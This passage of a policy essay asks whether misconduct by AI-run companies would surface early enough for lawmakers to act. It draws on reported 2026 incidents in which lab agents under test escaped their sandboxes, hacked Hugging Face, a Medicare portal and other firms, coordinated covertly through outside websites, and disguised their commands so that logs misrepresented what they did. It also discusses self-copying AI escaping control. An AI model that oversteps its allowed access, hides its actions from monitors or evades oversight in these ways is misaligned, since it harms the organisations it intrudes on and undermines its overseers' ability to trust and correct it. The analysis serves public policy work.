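*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that the law should be able to trace an AI's actions back to a human and to tell one AI agent from another. It proposes an "algorithmic corporation", which humans would own and AIs would run, and which could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. LoPucki fears that a company will hide the AI, but this proposal would use the company to label it. Dishonest founders would not volunteer for the label, so it would work only if banks and suppliers refused to deal with unlabelled AIs, much as Swedish firms wanted BankID from Mona.

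## How quickly did the AI incidents of 2026 come to light, and what did legislators do?

In each of the best-documented AI incidents of 2026, AI agents under test at a laboratory broke into the computers of organisations outside the test. The public learned who was responsible between ten days and about four and a half months later. Legislators were holding hearings by the autumn, but by early December the United States Congress had passed no law in response, and Australia's government was planning a law for 2027.

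These incidents are the nearest available test of whether an AI-run entity's misconduct would come to light, but in most ways their misconduct was easier to uncover. The agents belonged to large laboratories that kept logs, employed people who could search them and could admit what they found. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI was spending more than US$500,000 a day on AI models that combed through about 50 petabytes of its records. A gift shop run by an agent could not afford even one day of such a search. In one respect the misconduct was harder to uncover, because these agents had no customers or staff who might have complained.

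### From act to disclosure

The Medicare break-in happened on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia, and the table uses Australian dates for it. Anthropic and Google gave only the month of their earliest incidents, so the table shows their lags as ranges.

| Case | Act | Who found it, and when | Disclosure | Lag in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, at the time; OpenAI recognised its own agents on 20 July | Attack made public 16 July, OpenAI's part on 21 July | 5 to the news, 10 to the culprit |
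| OpenAI's agent and the Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, in a review of old records, by 12 August | Government told 10 September; public in late September | 54 to discovery, 83 to the government, at least 96 to the public |
| Anthropic's test breaches | From April | Anthropic, in a review of old records, 24 July | Victims told 27 July; public 30 July | 85–114 to discovery, 91–120 to the public |
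| Google's Gemini | May | Google's testing contractor, which told Google in late July | 18 September, after a press report | 110–140 to the public |

All four delays are much shorter than the 41 months it took the British public to learn of Hastings's unexplained money, but three are longer than the seven weeks that news of the 1857 rebellion took to travel by sea and land.

Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had gone to law enforcement, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI found out. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the attack on the day of the announcement. Three days later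 it noticed that agents had been attacking its own research systems, and on 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details found in the investigation. Hugging Face had already cancelled them, and OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

OpenAI had missed earlier signs. According to the technical report it published on 26 August, agents began leaving messages for one another on an internal service in May, and one team noticed this and some forbidden internet access around 26 May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. After a second alarm on 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline. It resumed its cyber tests two days later, and the attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July, more than six weeks after people inside the company had noticed part of the problem. OpenAI accepts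 that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response, and says the leaders responsible did not grasp their significance.

Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the incident but could not settle when OpenAI knew of it. OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026) reports that they found more than 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The reviewers also found that some agents had disguised what they were doing, so that the record showed different commands from those they had run. This happened at some point in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts METR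 evaluated, and METR called it small-scale. Even so, an AI-run entity's logs may not be a reliable record of what it did.

Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs two days after OpenAI's admission, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Within a day it had found three incidents, in which its Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, a contractor that helped run the tests, had left the connection open. In the worst case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of real data and carried on after recognising that the target was real. The newest of the three models stopped when it recognised that its target was real.

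Anthropic reached two of the three victims before it published, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic already had three months of records, and searching them took a day once somebody had a reason to do it. It concedes that it and Irregular could have checked the records more thoroughly.

Google had the same kind of accident with the same contractor, but chose not to announce it. In May its Gemini model broke into three companies, one of which shared a name with the fictional target of the exercise. Irregular told Google in late July, after the news about OpenAI. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google initially decided not to publish because Gemini had done no damage, and it compared the episode to researchers reporting security flaws. It informed the three companies and the federal authorities, but confirmed the incidents publicly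 only when The Wall Street Journal asked. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* adds that Google did not consider them a failure of the model's training, because Gemini stopped when it found that the companies were real.

Google's reasons are not absurd, but they let the company that had caused the harm decide what counted as harm. The Wall Street Journal reported Google's incident before Google did, just as Hugging Face had announced OpenAI's before OpenAI did.

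The four cases are also less independent than they look, because the attack on Hugging Face brought the other three to light. It prompted Anthropic, OpenAI and apparently Irregular to review their old tests. If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, or if its security staff had been less alert, the April, May and June break-ins might still be unknown. The table also omits any incidents that remain undiscovered. OpenAI's agents had hacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May, but the company revealed this only after the July attack. Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face hack by rogue AI agents* says that Reuters reporters found OpenAI's agents using a German-language wiki and more than ten other websites to communicate, and that the full extent may not yet be known. By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

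### Australia: an email nobody expected

The Medicare case shows how long an incident can go unreported after it is discovered. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some data that was not public. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records. The company had documented the incident by 12 August but waited another 29 days before it wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the case day by day from nearly 100 pages of official messages, which a minister released on 23 November at a senator's request.

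OpenAI sent the message to an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff opened it almost 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on the fifth day and rated the impact as low. The prime minister's office heard on the ninth day. After reading that OpenAI was about to publish other incidents, an aide to Katy Gallagher, the responsible minister, asked on 18 September whether this would be one of them. The agency's security chief later replied that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without "mutual agreement". Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, told the public in the last week or so of September. OpenAI accounts for 83 days of the delay and the government for about two weeks, part of which it spent checking the claim and closing the portal.

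The parliamentary hearing took place on 6 October, less than a fortnight after Albanese's announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, who began with an apology. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling anyone, and agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email.

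Parliament could move fast because the committee was already holding an inquiry into AI. It spent part of the same week on musicians' and authors' copyright. Burke's committee was also already holding an inquiry when it came across Hastings's money.

Public embarrassment appears to have changed OpenAI's behaviour before any law did. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Kwon told the committee the company now monitored training in real time and had told the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. He also supported making it a legal duty to report such incidents, which the government is considering. Ministers set up a task force and a rapid review, and the breach has strengthened their case for an AI safety law in 2027. None of this binds OpenAI yet, and the company could relax its own 48-hour standard when fewer people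 are watching.

### Washington: questions, subpoenas and a pledge

American legislators reacted more slowly, though Hugging Face is an American company. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation on 9 September, 50 days after OpenAI's admission. He sent Altman 16 questions and accused OpenAI of letting the tests continue even though it knew the agents were misbehaving. The timeline of alarms in OpenAI's report partly supports this accusation, but METR's review did not cover it.

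In the meantime, OpenAI and the outside reviewers had published their reports, which gave senators details to ask about. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, also announced that he was leaving Anthropic because he thought the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety. Associated Press' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) described lawmakers as responding to his warning as well as to the hack. Coxon is a closer equivalent to the Company's aggrieved insiders than an AI-run business without staff could produce.

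Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing, titled "Rogue AI", on 30 September. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that Altman declined to appear there too. Hawley wanted developers to pay for any damage their systems cause, as manufacturers of faulty products do. Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for more public reporting of incidents. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that the hearing ended without agreement on what to do next and that Hawley's view put him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

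The day before, President Trump had instead signed a voluntary accord with the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, under which internal and external auditors would assess the safety of AI systems. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself and has resisted anything that might slow it down, because he sees AI as vital to competition with China and to the stock market. Supporters called the pledge "morally binding", but Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, replied at the hearing that a company could simply stop being morally bound.

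Regulators and courts could act without a new statute. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) cites a report that the inquiry had been under way for months, so it may have begun for reasons other than the incidents. The FTC issued its first legal demands for documents in mid-October (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that they covered marketing and privacy policies as well as security incidents and safeguards, and that eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI the day before. A campaign group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology,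 had already asked a California court to bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's computers without permission. OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

### What was already under way

Several laws and bills that look like responses to the July incidents predate them. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, New York had finished its RAISE Act by the spring, and an Illinois bill, SB 315, was under way before the summer. The White House published a legislative framework in March. The most important bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, was sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and dates from June. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes it as requiring incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that poses an imminent risk of catastrophe.

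Before the agents broke into Hugging Face, people were already discussing which shock would move regulators. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) describes a conference in Dublin that spring where the strategist Simon MacDougall said that the biggest event does not always lead to a new rule, and that timing, public pressure, media reaction and the way shocks combine all matter. The panel had put cyberattacks first on its list, while another speaker expected incidents involving children to provoke the strongest reaction. That has not been borne out in Congress so far, where a bill on children's online safety has stalled repeatedly despite support from both parties.

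The proposals that clearly came after July are generally more drastic or more specific. In September Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a House Democrat, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until a federal agency exists to regulate it. Hawley and a Democratic colleague have a bill that would let victims sue over hacking by AI agents. Crowell & Moring discuss it alongside the recent breaches but don't give its date.

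A bipartisan group of senators also negotiated a general bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the September draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, allowed the government to block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, including some that had already passed. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, doubted that the group could even introduce a bill before the November election. The House was in recess until the election.

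### Where matters stood in early December

The Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. From January they will hold at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to widen its incident reporting and override only weaker state laws, and she may go ahead without Obernolte. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of AI failures as they happen.

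Trump can still veto whatever they pass. Overriding him takes two-thirds of each house, so on these numbers Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also disagree about whether to create a special committee on AI, partly because the chairs of existing committees do not want to lose control of the subject. On 4 December, Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas might make it into a final law. The candidates include federal safety standards, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that would let companies shut their systems down. Nat Purser, whose institute campaigns for compulsory audits, was more optimistic than a year earlier because the public was paying attention and several states were passing laws.

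Congress responded faster to a more conventional scandal. On 29 October The New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a businesswoman close to Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Huang acknowledged an affair with her and resigned, but he was back in his job within eleven days, after Trump pressed the board. He testified in the Senate on 3 December, 35 days after the story broke. Hawley's hearing on the agents came 71 days after OpenAI's admission and took place without Altman. The leaders of both parties in the House also supported adding limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill.

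The Nvidia affair involved a famous man and a foreign rival, and readers could understand it without a technical explanation. Supporters of chip legislation also had practical advantages that had little to do with outrage. Several chip bills were already drafted, and supporters could attach their proposals to the defence bill that Congress passes every year, which gave them a deadline. Supporters of a law on AI agents had no comparable bill to use.

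### Did opinion move?

Americans were worried about AI long before July 2026, and polls show at most a small rise in concern afterwards. The table gives the poll questions as the press reported them.

| When | Who asked | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | YouGov, for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute | Should AI development slow down or speed up? | Slow down 72%, speed up 8% |
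| August and September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | Is AI having a positive or a negative impact on society? | Negative: 36% in August, 39% in September |
| September 2026 | Reuters/Ipsos | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| September 2026 | AP-NORC | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

The fall from 72 to 55 per cent does not mean that people had relaxed, because the 2026 question came from a different pollster and about a third of respondents were unsure or gave no answer. Axios' *Americans distrust AI giants* (2023) reports that 86 per cent of respondents in the 2023 poll also thought AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe, and notes that the institute behind the poll favours a cautious approach.

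Reuters/Ipsos provides the only real polling series. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that September's 39 per cent was the highest since the pollster began asking in March, and so higher than any reading from before the incidents. But the poll had 1,277 respondents, and a three-point rise in a month could easily be chance with samples of that size.

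The September polls also came just after Coxon's resignation and a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for the industry to slow down. Some 69 per cent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents had followed the news of such calls, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the hacks from the effect of company insiders saying they were frightened. The only reading for Australia is an August survey, taken before the news about Medicare, in which 44 per cent saw AI as a risk and 17 per cent as an opportunity.

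Despite broad worry about AI, very few people wanted to halt it completely, since most thought the country had to develop it faster than China, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which drew on a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults in mid-September. People wanted more government restriction, but they also shared some of Trump's reasons for resisting it. In an AP-NORC poll, about 80 per cent said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 67 per cent disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party had an advantage on the issue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

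The clearest change was in how much the subject mattered to voters. In one exit poll in November, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But the question combined AI with data centres, and people had been bothered by data centres' noise and worried about electricity bills well before any agent attacked Hugging Face. On election day, voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. The Senate's one big vote in this area that month, 73 to 25 on 9 November, advanced a bill on building permits and the cost of supplying data centres with power.

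## Would a scandal come early enough for legislators to act?

A scandal would probably come early enough for legislators to act if AI-run entities grew about as fast as ordinary companies. If their wealth doubled every few months, it would probably come too late, because legislators tend to need a year or more to pass a law even when the public is angry. Today's AI-run businesses are tiny and mostly lose money, so they give little idea of how fast a successful one would grow.

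Some people who worry about AI expect a "warning shot" to prompt governments to act in time, meaning an AI incident that is alarming but survivable and leads people to expect worse. A scandal over an AI-run company could be a warning shot only if people took it as a sign of something larger than one company's bad conduct.

### Eight tests for a warning shot

In August 2026, researchers who want governments to halt work on the most advanced AI proposed eight tests of whether a warning shot would lead to effective action. They graded an AI-caused pandemic, three military uses of AI and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and concluded that there might well be no warning shot that produced an adequate response. They listed but did not grade an AI that has escaped human control and has its own money and computers, and they did not consider a company that an AI runs more or less within the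 law. The verdicts in the table therefore apply their tests to a new case, and the researchers might disagree with the results.

The table assumes an AI-run company that starts small, makes money by trading, breaks some rules as it grows, and spends part of its profits on gaining political allies.

| Test | What it asks | The AI-run company | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely | Will such an event happen? | Small trials have already produced lies and unfair pay, but a large AI-run company may never exist | Uncertain |
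| Timely | Will it happen while legislators can still prevent worse? | Depends on how fast the company grows | Uncertain |
| Visceral | Will people feel it? | Most of the evidence would be contracts and accounts | Fail, unless it hurts people |
| Sudden | Will there be one moment that everybody notices? | Wealth and influence build up slowly | Fail, unless it collapses |
| Unexpected | Will it surprise people enough to change their minds? | Many expect AI to misbehave, but few expect it to own a large business | Uncertain |
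| Attributed | Will people think AI caused it? | They may blame the owner, or just a bad company | Uncertain |
| Provoking backlash | Will people want to restrain AI? | Customers and investors may like the company | Uncertain |
| Response ready | Does a proposal exist, with people to push it? | Bills exist, but they mostly concern the developers of large models | Partial pass |

In 2015 hackers cut the power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security business. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They did no physical damage, but the company stopped pumping, drivers queued for petrol and the White House intervened. People react viscerally when something they use every day stops working, so an AI-run company that operated a payment service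 or a chain of pharmacies would cause a scandal much sooner than one that traded bonds.

A badly run company is more likely to cause the kind of sudden crisis that gets legislators' attention. The East India Company became insolvent within a few months in 1772, which forced Parliament to look at its affairs. An AI-run company that could not pay its suppliers would attract attention in the same way, but one that always paid on time could become much richer before anyone had a reason to investigate it.

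An event does not have to pass all eight tests to lead to a law. The rebellion of 1857 was sudden and visceral, and a proposal was ready, but the rebellion did badly on the attribution test because most of the anger fell on the rebels rather than the Company. Parliament abolished the Company's government anyway. In 1773 the loan made up for whatever the outrage lacked. The tests are probably more useful for judging how much outrage alone could do than for predicting whether a law will pass. The backlash test is also hard to apply in advance, because it requires predicting how people will react, which is most of what anyone would want to know.

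Advocates can do most about the last test, because they can draft a proposal before a scandal happens. Congress had a proposal very quickly in 2026. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported on 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, that a new House bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. It covers operators that offer such a system to others only if they earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it might not have covered the attack that prompted it, because OpenAI's agents were in a test.

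The bill would reach an AI-run company that rented one of the largest models, because the Homeland Security Department could order the provider to slow the model or shut it down. But stopping a widely used model to deal with one customer would be hard to justify. The bill might not cover a company that ran a free, downloadable model, since that model may not have earned anyone $500 million. Legislators drafted this response for a laboratory that loses control of its own system, so it does not fit a business that nobody is supervising.

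### Harm that never becomes an event

The most worrying possibility is that no scandal would occur at all. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. In their account, people keep some control by voting and choosing what to buy, and some because employers need workers and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI replaces people in these roles, institutions have less reason to serve them. Businesses that rely on AI gain money and use it to influence policy, which then favours more AI. Each step may look like ordinary progress, and the economy may be growing, so no single event would provoke a scandal.

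*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, a 2025 study of how AI catastrophes might unfold, describes the same gap, noting that gradual loss of control involves many AI systems and has no single defining event. A hundred AI-run companies that each took a little business from human competitors would not be a focusing event in Birkland's sense.

Apparent prosperity hid Bengal's losses in much the same way until Burke went through the Company's accounts. Kulveit and colleagues want governments to measure the change directly, for example by tracking what share of the economy comes from AI rather than human workers. Such figures would not cause a scandal by themselves, but they might draw attention if they rose quickly enough, as DeLeo and his co-authors suggest for disasters that build slowly.

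Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this kind of scenario treats society as passive. He argues that Kulveit's feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real societies notice what is happening to them and organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly to win rules on AI. He expects conflict, reversals and different outcomes in different countries rather than a steady decline.

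Jedlička is right that people would resist, and Kulveit and his co-authors probably underestimate how much. But resistance does not always lead legislators to control the people who own the machines. In 1812, for example, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death. Jedlička also expects people who depend on AI for their living to band together to defend it, and he accepts that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. The resistance he predicts would make a crisis more likely, which would help with the test of suddenness, but the legislature could take either side.

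### Blame, remedies and dependence

People may notice the harm but blame someone else. In Bengal the council blamed Indian officers and landholders for the rice monopolies, and in Madras the commissioners blamed Indian officials for the torture. Those with the power to hold an inquiry tended to blame people below them. With an AI-run company, the obvious person to blame would be the owner, or a customer who had misused its services. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu, 2026) describes a related problem with robots, where the firm that supplies the AI model may control what a robot can do while the injuries and job losses occur in another company's warehouse.

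Blaming the owner would often be fair, and it might be enough. A person who sets up an AI-run company and takes the profits has good reason to supervise it if a court can make him pay for the damage. But owner liability wouldn't help with a company that had no owner, and a public that saw each case as one greedy person's fraud would feel no need for a law about AI.

The public may also blame AI for a scandal and still ask for more of it. *Will there be warning shots?*, written for If Anyone Builds It by people who think superintelligent AI would kill everyone, imagines a terrorist using AI to make a biological weapon and the laboratories then insisting that they must hurry to build a better AI for defence. Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign, it argued that the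 same abilities made Claude crucial for defending computers. This argument is hard to resist because it may well be true.

A clear warning can alarm a country into speeding up. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Within a year Congress had responded with a law that put large sums into education, and by 1959 the National Science Foundation's budget had tripled. If an AI-run company in China began to beat American rivals, Congress might respond by removing limits on American ones.

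A late scandal could be useless if society already depended on the entity involved. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a 2025 survey of dangers from AI, tells a story in which an automated economy at first improves people's lives, so nobody revolts. By the time the pattern is obvious, automated systems run so much that switching them off would bring immediate collapse. The story isn't a forecast, but the Company's history has a milder parallel. The state relied on the Company's payments, so when the Company ran out of cash, Parliament lent it money instead of closing it. That dependence made ministers reluctant to destroy the Company, but it also gave them a reason to control it. The same might be true of an AI-run bank that had become too important to fail.

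### Would people know what they were looking at?

An American campaigner for a pause in AI development has made a more basic criticism of the hope for warning shots. She argues that an event works as a warning only if people already have a worldview in which it means something, can recognise it quickly, and can see what to do next. Otherwise, it usually causes confusion.

Her example is an AI that controls equipment in intensive care units and decides that the cheapest and kindest course is to let the patients die. The first reports come from one hospital at a time and attribute the deaths to different causes, such as a power cut or a faulty update. Lawyers look for whatever explanation protects their clients. By the time investigators find the real cause, most people have settled on an earlier explanation or lost interest. Those who believe the findings may start arguing about end-of-life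 care.

Readers of the London papers could blame the Bengal famine on drought, smallpox or hoarding. The charge against the Company spread partly because Britons already knew about nabobs, the Company men who had come home rich from India.

The public in 2026 pictures rogue AI as it appears in films, where machines attack people. That picture helped readers grasp the Hugging Face story, but it helps them much less with an AI-run company that pays its taxes, employs nobody, owns three hundred blocks of flats and raises the rents. They would recognise a greedy landlord and might stop there. The campaigner concludes that people who want regulation should spend their time explaining the danger before anything happens. Her advice is sound even if she exaggerates how confused people would be, because explaining the danger early would help whether or not a crisis came.

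### Reasons to expect better than 1770

News now travels in hours. If an AI-run company poisoned its customers today, the papers would report it tomorrow, whereas reports from Bengal had to cross two oceans. But somebody still has to notice an incident before it can be reported, and in 2026 that took weeks or months in every case except the attack on Hugging Face.

Skilled people are also watching for trouble, as Hugging Face's security staff were in July. An AI-run company would have competitors who wanted to know how it set its prices, and banks that wanted their loans back. Such observers are better placed than Bolts or Francis, who had to come home before anyone in Parliament would listen to them. But they look mainly for threats to themselves, so a competitor would have little reason to report an AI-run company that cheated only its tenants.

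The most important difference from the East India Company may be that many victims of AI-run entities can vote. *How to Count AIs* responds to the fear that people will gradually lose power to AI by arguing that the remedy is political, because humans will still vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Bengalis had none of these powers. The elections of November 2026 give some support to this view. Crowell & Moring note that one new member from Michigan had built his candidacy on opposing a local data centre. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster than Congress. They report that Democrats won full control of six more states, and that many of the party's candidates had promised to deal with data centres and digital surveillance.

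But voters were reacting to buildings, and a data centre is the closest modern equivalent of a nabob's country house. An AI-run company that rents its computing would have no such building for its neighbours to resent. Some victims would also live abroad. Australians whose government had lost data to an OpenAI agent could press their own parliament for a law, but they could not vote for the US Congress, which supervises the company.

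David Krueger, an AI researcher and one of Kulveit's co-authors, argues in an essay on warning shots that governments may not need a disaster before they act. He has watched concern about AI grow for more than fifteen years, and very fast since the start of 2026. Job losses, smaller incidents or public statements by experts could create the will to act. His main argument is that AI differs from the industrial accidents people use as examples. Politicians could usually wait after those accidents because their own lives were not at stake, but a single AI disaster might kill them along with everybody else. He expects them to treat AI like a possible war with a rival power once they realise this. He points out that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before anyone had detonated one.

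The nuclear example supports both sides. Governments that foresaw the power of the bomb hurried to build it, and although the United States and the Soviet Union both said after the war that they wanted disarmament, they never agreed on how. Legislators did act out of fear for themselves in 1858. But an AI-run company that quietly gets rich does not threaten legislators' lives, and it may contribute to their campaigns. Krueger's argument applies to AI that could kill everyone, but it is much weaker for the kind of company in the table.

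Events in Washington give his view partial support. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that three senators from both parties were working on a safety bill largely because Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. If so, one insider's warning moved them more than the hacking did. Five days later, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive while Trump opposed regulation, and by the end of the month the talks had stalled. So politicians can take up a subject without a disaster, but they had not passed anything. An AI-run company with no staff would also have no insider who could resign and warn them, as Coxon did.

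### What a delay costs

If an AI-run entity's resources double every T months and legislators take L months to act, its resources grow by a factor of 2^(L/T) in that time. Halving the doubling time has the same effect on this growth as doubling the delay.

The table uses delays from the Company's history and from the Medicare breach of June 2026, which OpenAI reported to the Australian government about twelve weeks later. Both values of T are assumptions because nobody has measured how fast a successful AI-run entity grows. Doubling every 12 months would be fast for an ordinary business but not unheard of. Doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year.

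| Delay | L, in months | Growth if T is 12 months | Growth if T is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare breach, from the act to notice | 2.8 | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| The same breach, if a law followed a year after the act | 12 | 2 times | 8 times |
| Rebellion of 1857, from the mutiny to the Act | 15 | 2.4 times | 13 times |
| Bengal famine to the Regulating Act | 36 | 8 times | 512 times |
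| Hastings's unexplained money to Pitt's India Act | 50 | 18 times | about 5,800 times |

An entity that legislators hear about within twelve weeks is at most 1.6 times as large as when it did the harm, even on the faster assumption, so growth would matter little if they could act at once. Passing a law takes longer. Under a rule Liu proposes, a government's delay ends only when it has changed an enforceable duty, opened a formal review, paid out money for adjustment or delivered some other material help. Public statements and early consultations do not count. By that rule, the FTC's investigation counts as a response to the Hugging Face attack, if the attack prompted it, but a bill that has not passed does not. Broadband Breakfast reported that the kill-switch bill was still in committee on 26 November, four months after its introduction. An entity with a T of four months would have doubled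 in size over that period.

The Company grew far more slowly than either assumed rate. Its purchases with Bengal's taxes took roughly a decade to double after 1766. At that rate it would have grown by only about a fifth in the three years between the famine and the Regulating Act, but instead it ran out of money. Parliament could act slowly and still succeed because the Company was not getting much stronger while members argued. Without allowing for this, it is easy to read too much into Parliament's success.

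The answer therefore depends mainly on the assumed value of T. The delay before a law passes is fairly well known. A year is quick and several years are common, both for the Company and for modern disasters. With a three-year delay, switching between the two values of T changes the result by a factor of 64. No plausible improvement in reporting would change it as much unless legislators also passed laws much faster.

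T is unlikely to stay at four months for long. Nine doublings in a row would turn the $100,000 that Andon Labs gave its gift-shop agent into about $51 million, but that agent had lost most of its money after four months. Markets fill up, suppliers run short and competitors copy whatever works. Rapid growth also attracts attention, so a short T would probably shorten L as well. An entity could weaken that link by spreading its wealth over many small companies with no visible connection, and the gaps LoPucki found in company registers would make this easy. Even $51 million would not frighten a government, but the same nine doublings would matter far more for an entity that began with a billion dollars, perhaps because it took over an existing business.

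The calculation also depends on how large the entity would have to be to block a law, which nobody knows. If it had to be eight times its present size, legislators would have three doublings in which to act, or three years at the slower growth rate and one year at the faster. Australia's government expects to legislate in 2027, so it might narrowly miss the shorter deadline. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) studies how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He thinks there are no clear points of no return, warns that governments may learn where a threshold was only after passing it, and advises them to act early.

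Barnett's ratings of what governments could reverse suggest that an AI-run company's ability to copy itself may be a worse problem than its wealth. He rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, society's dependence on AI as difficult to reverse, and the release of AI systems that can copy themselves and find their own computers as almost impossible to reverse. A rich AI-run company with its money in ordinary banks belongs nearer the reversible end, because a court can freeze its accounts however late the scandal comes. Parliament took 85 years to remove the powers of the East India Company, an organisation with offices, an army and a list of shareholders. Legislators might have no second chance against an entity that had spent its profits on copying itself to servers nobody could find.
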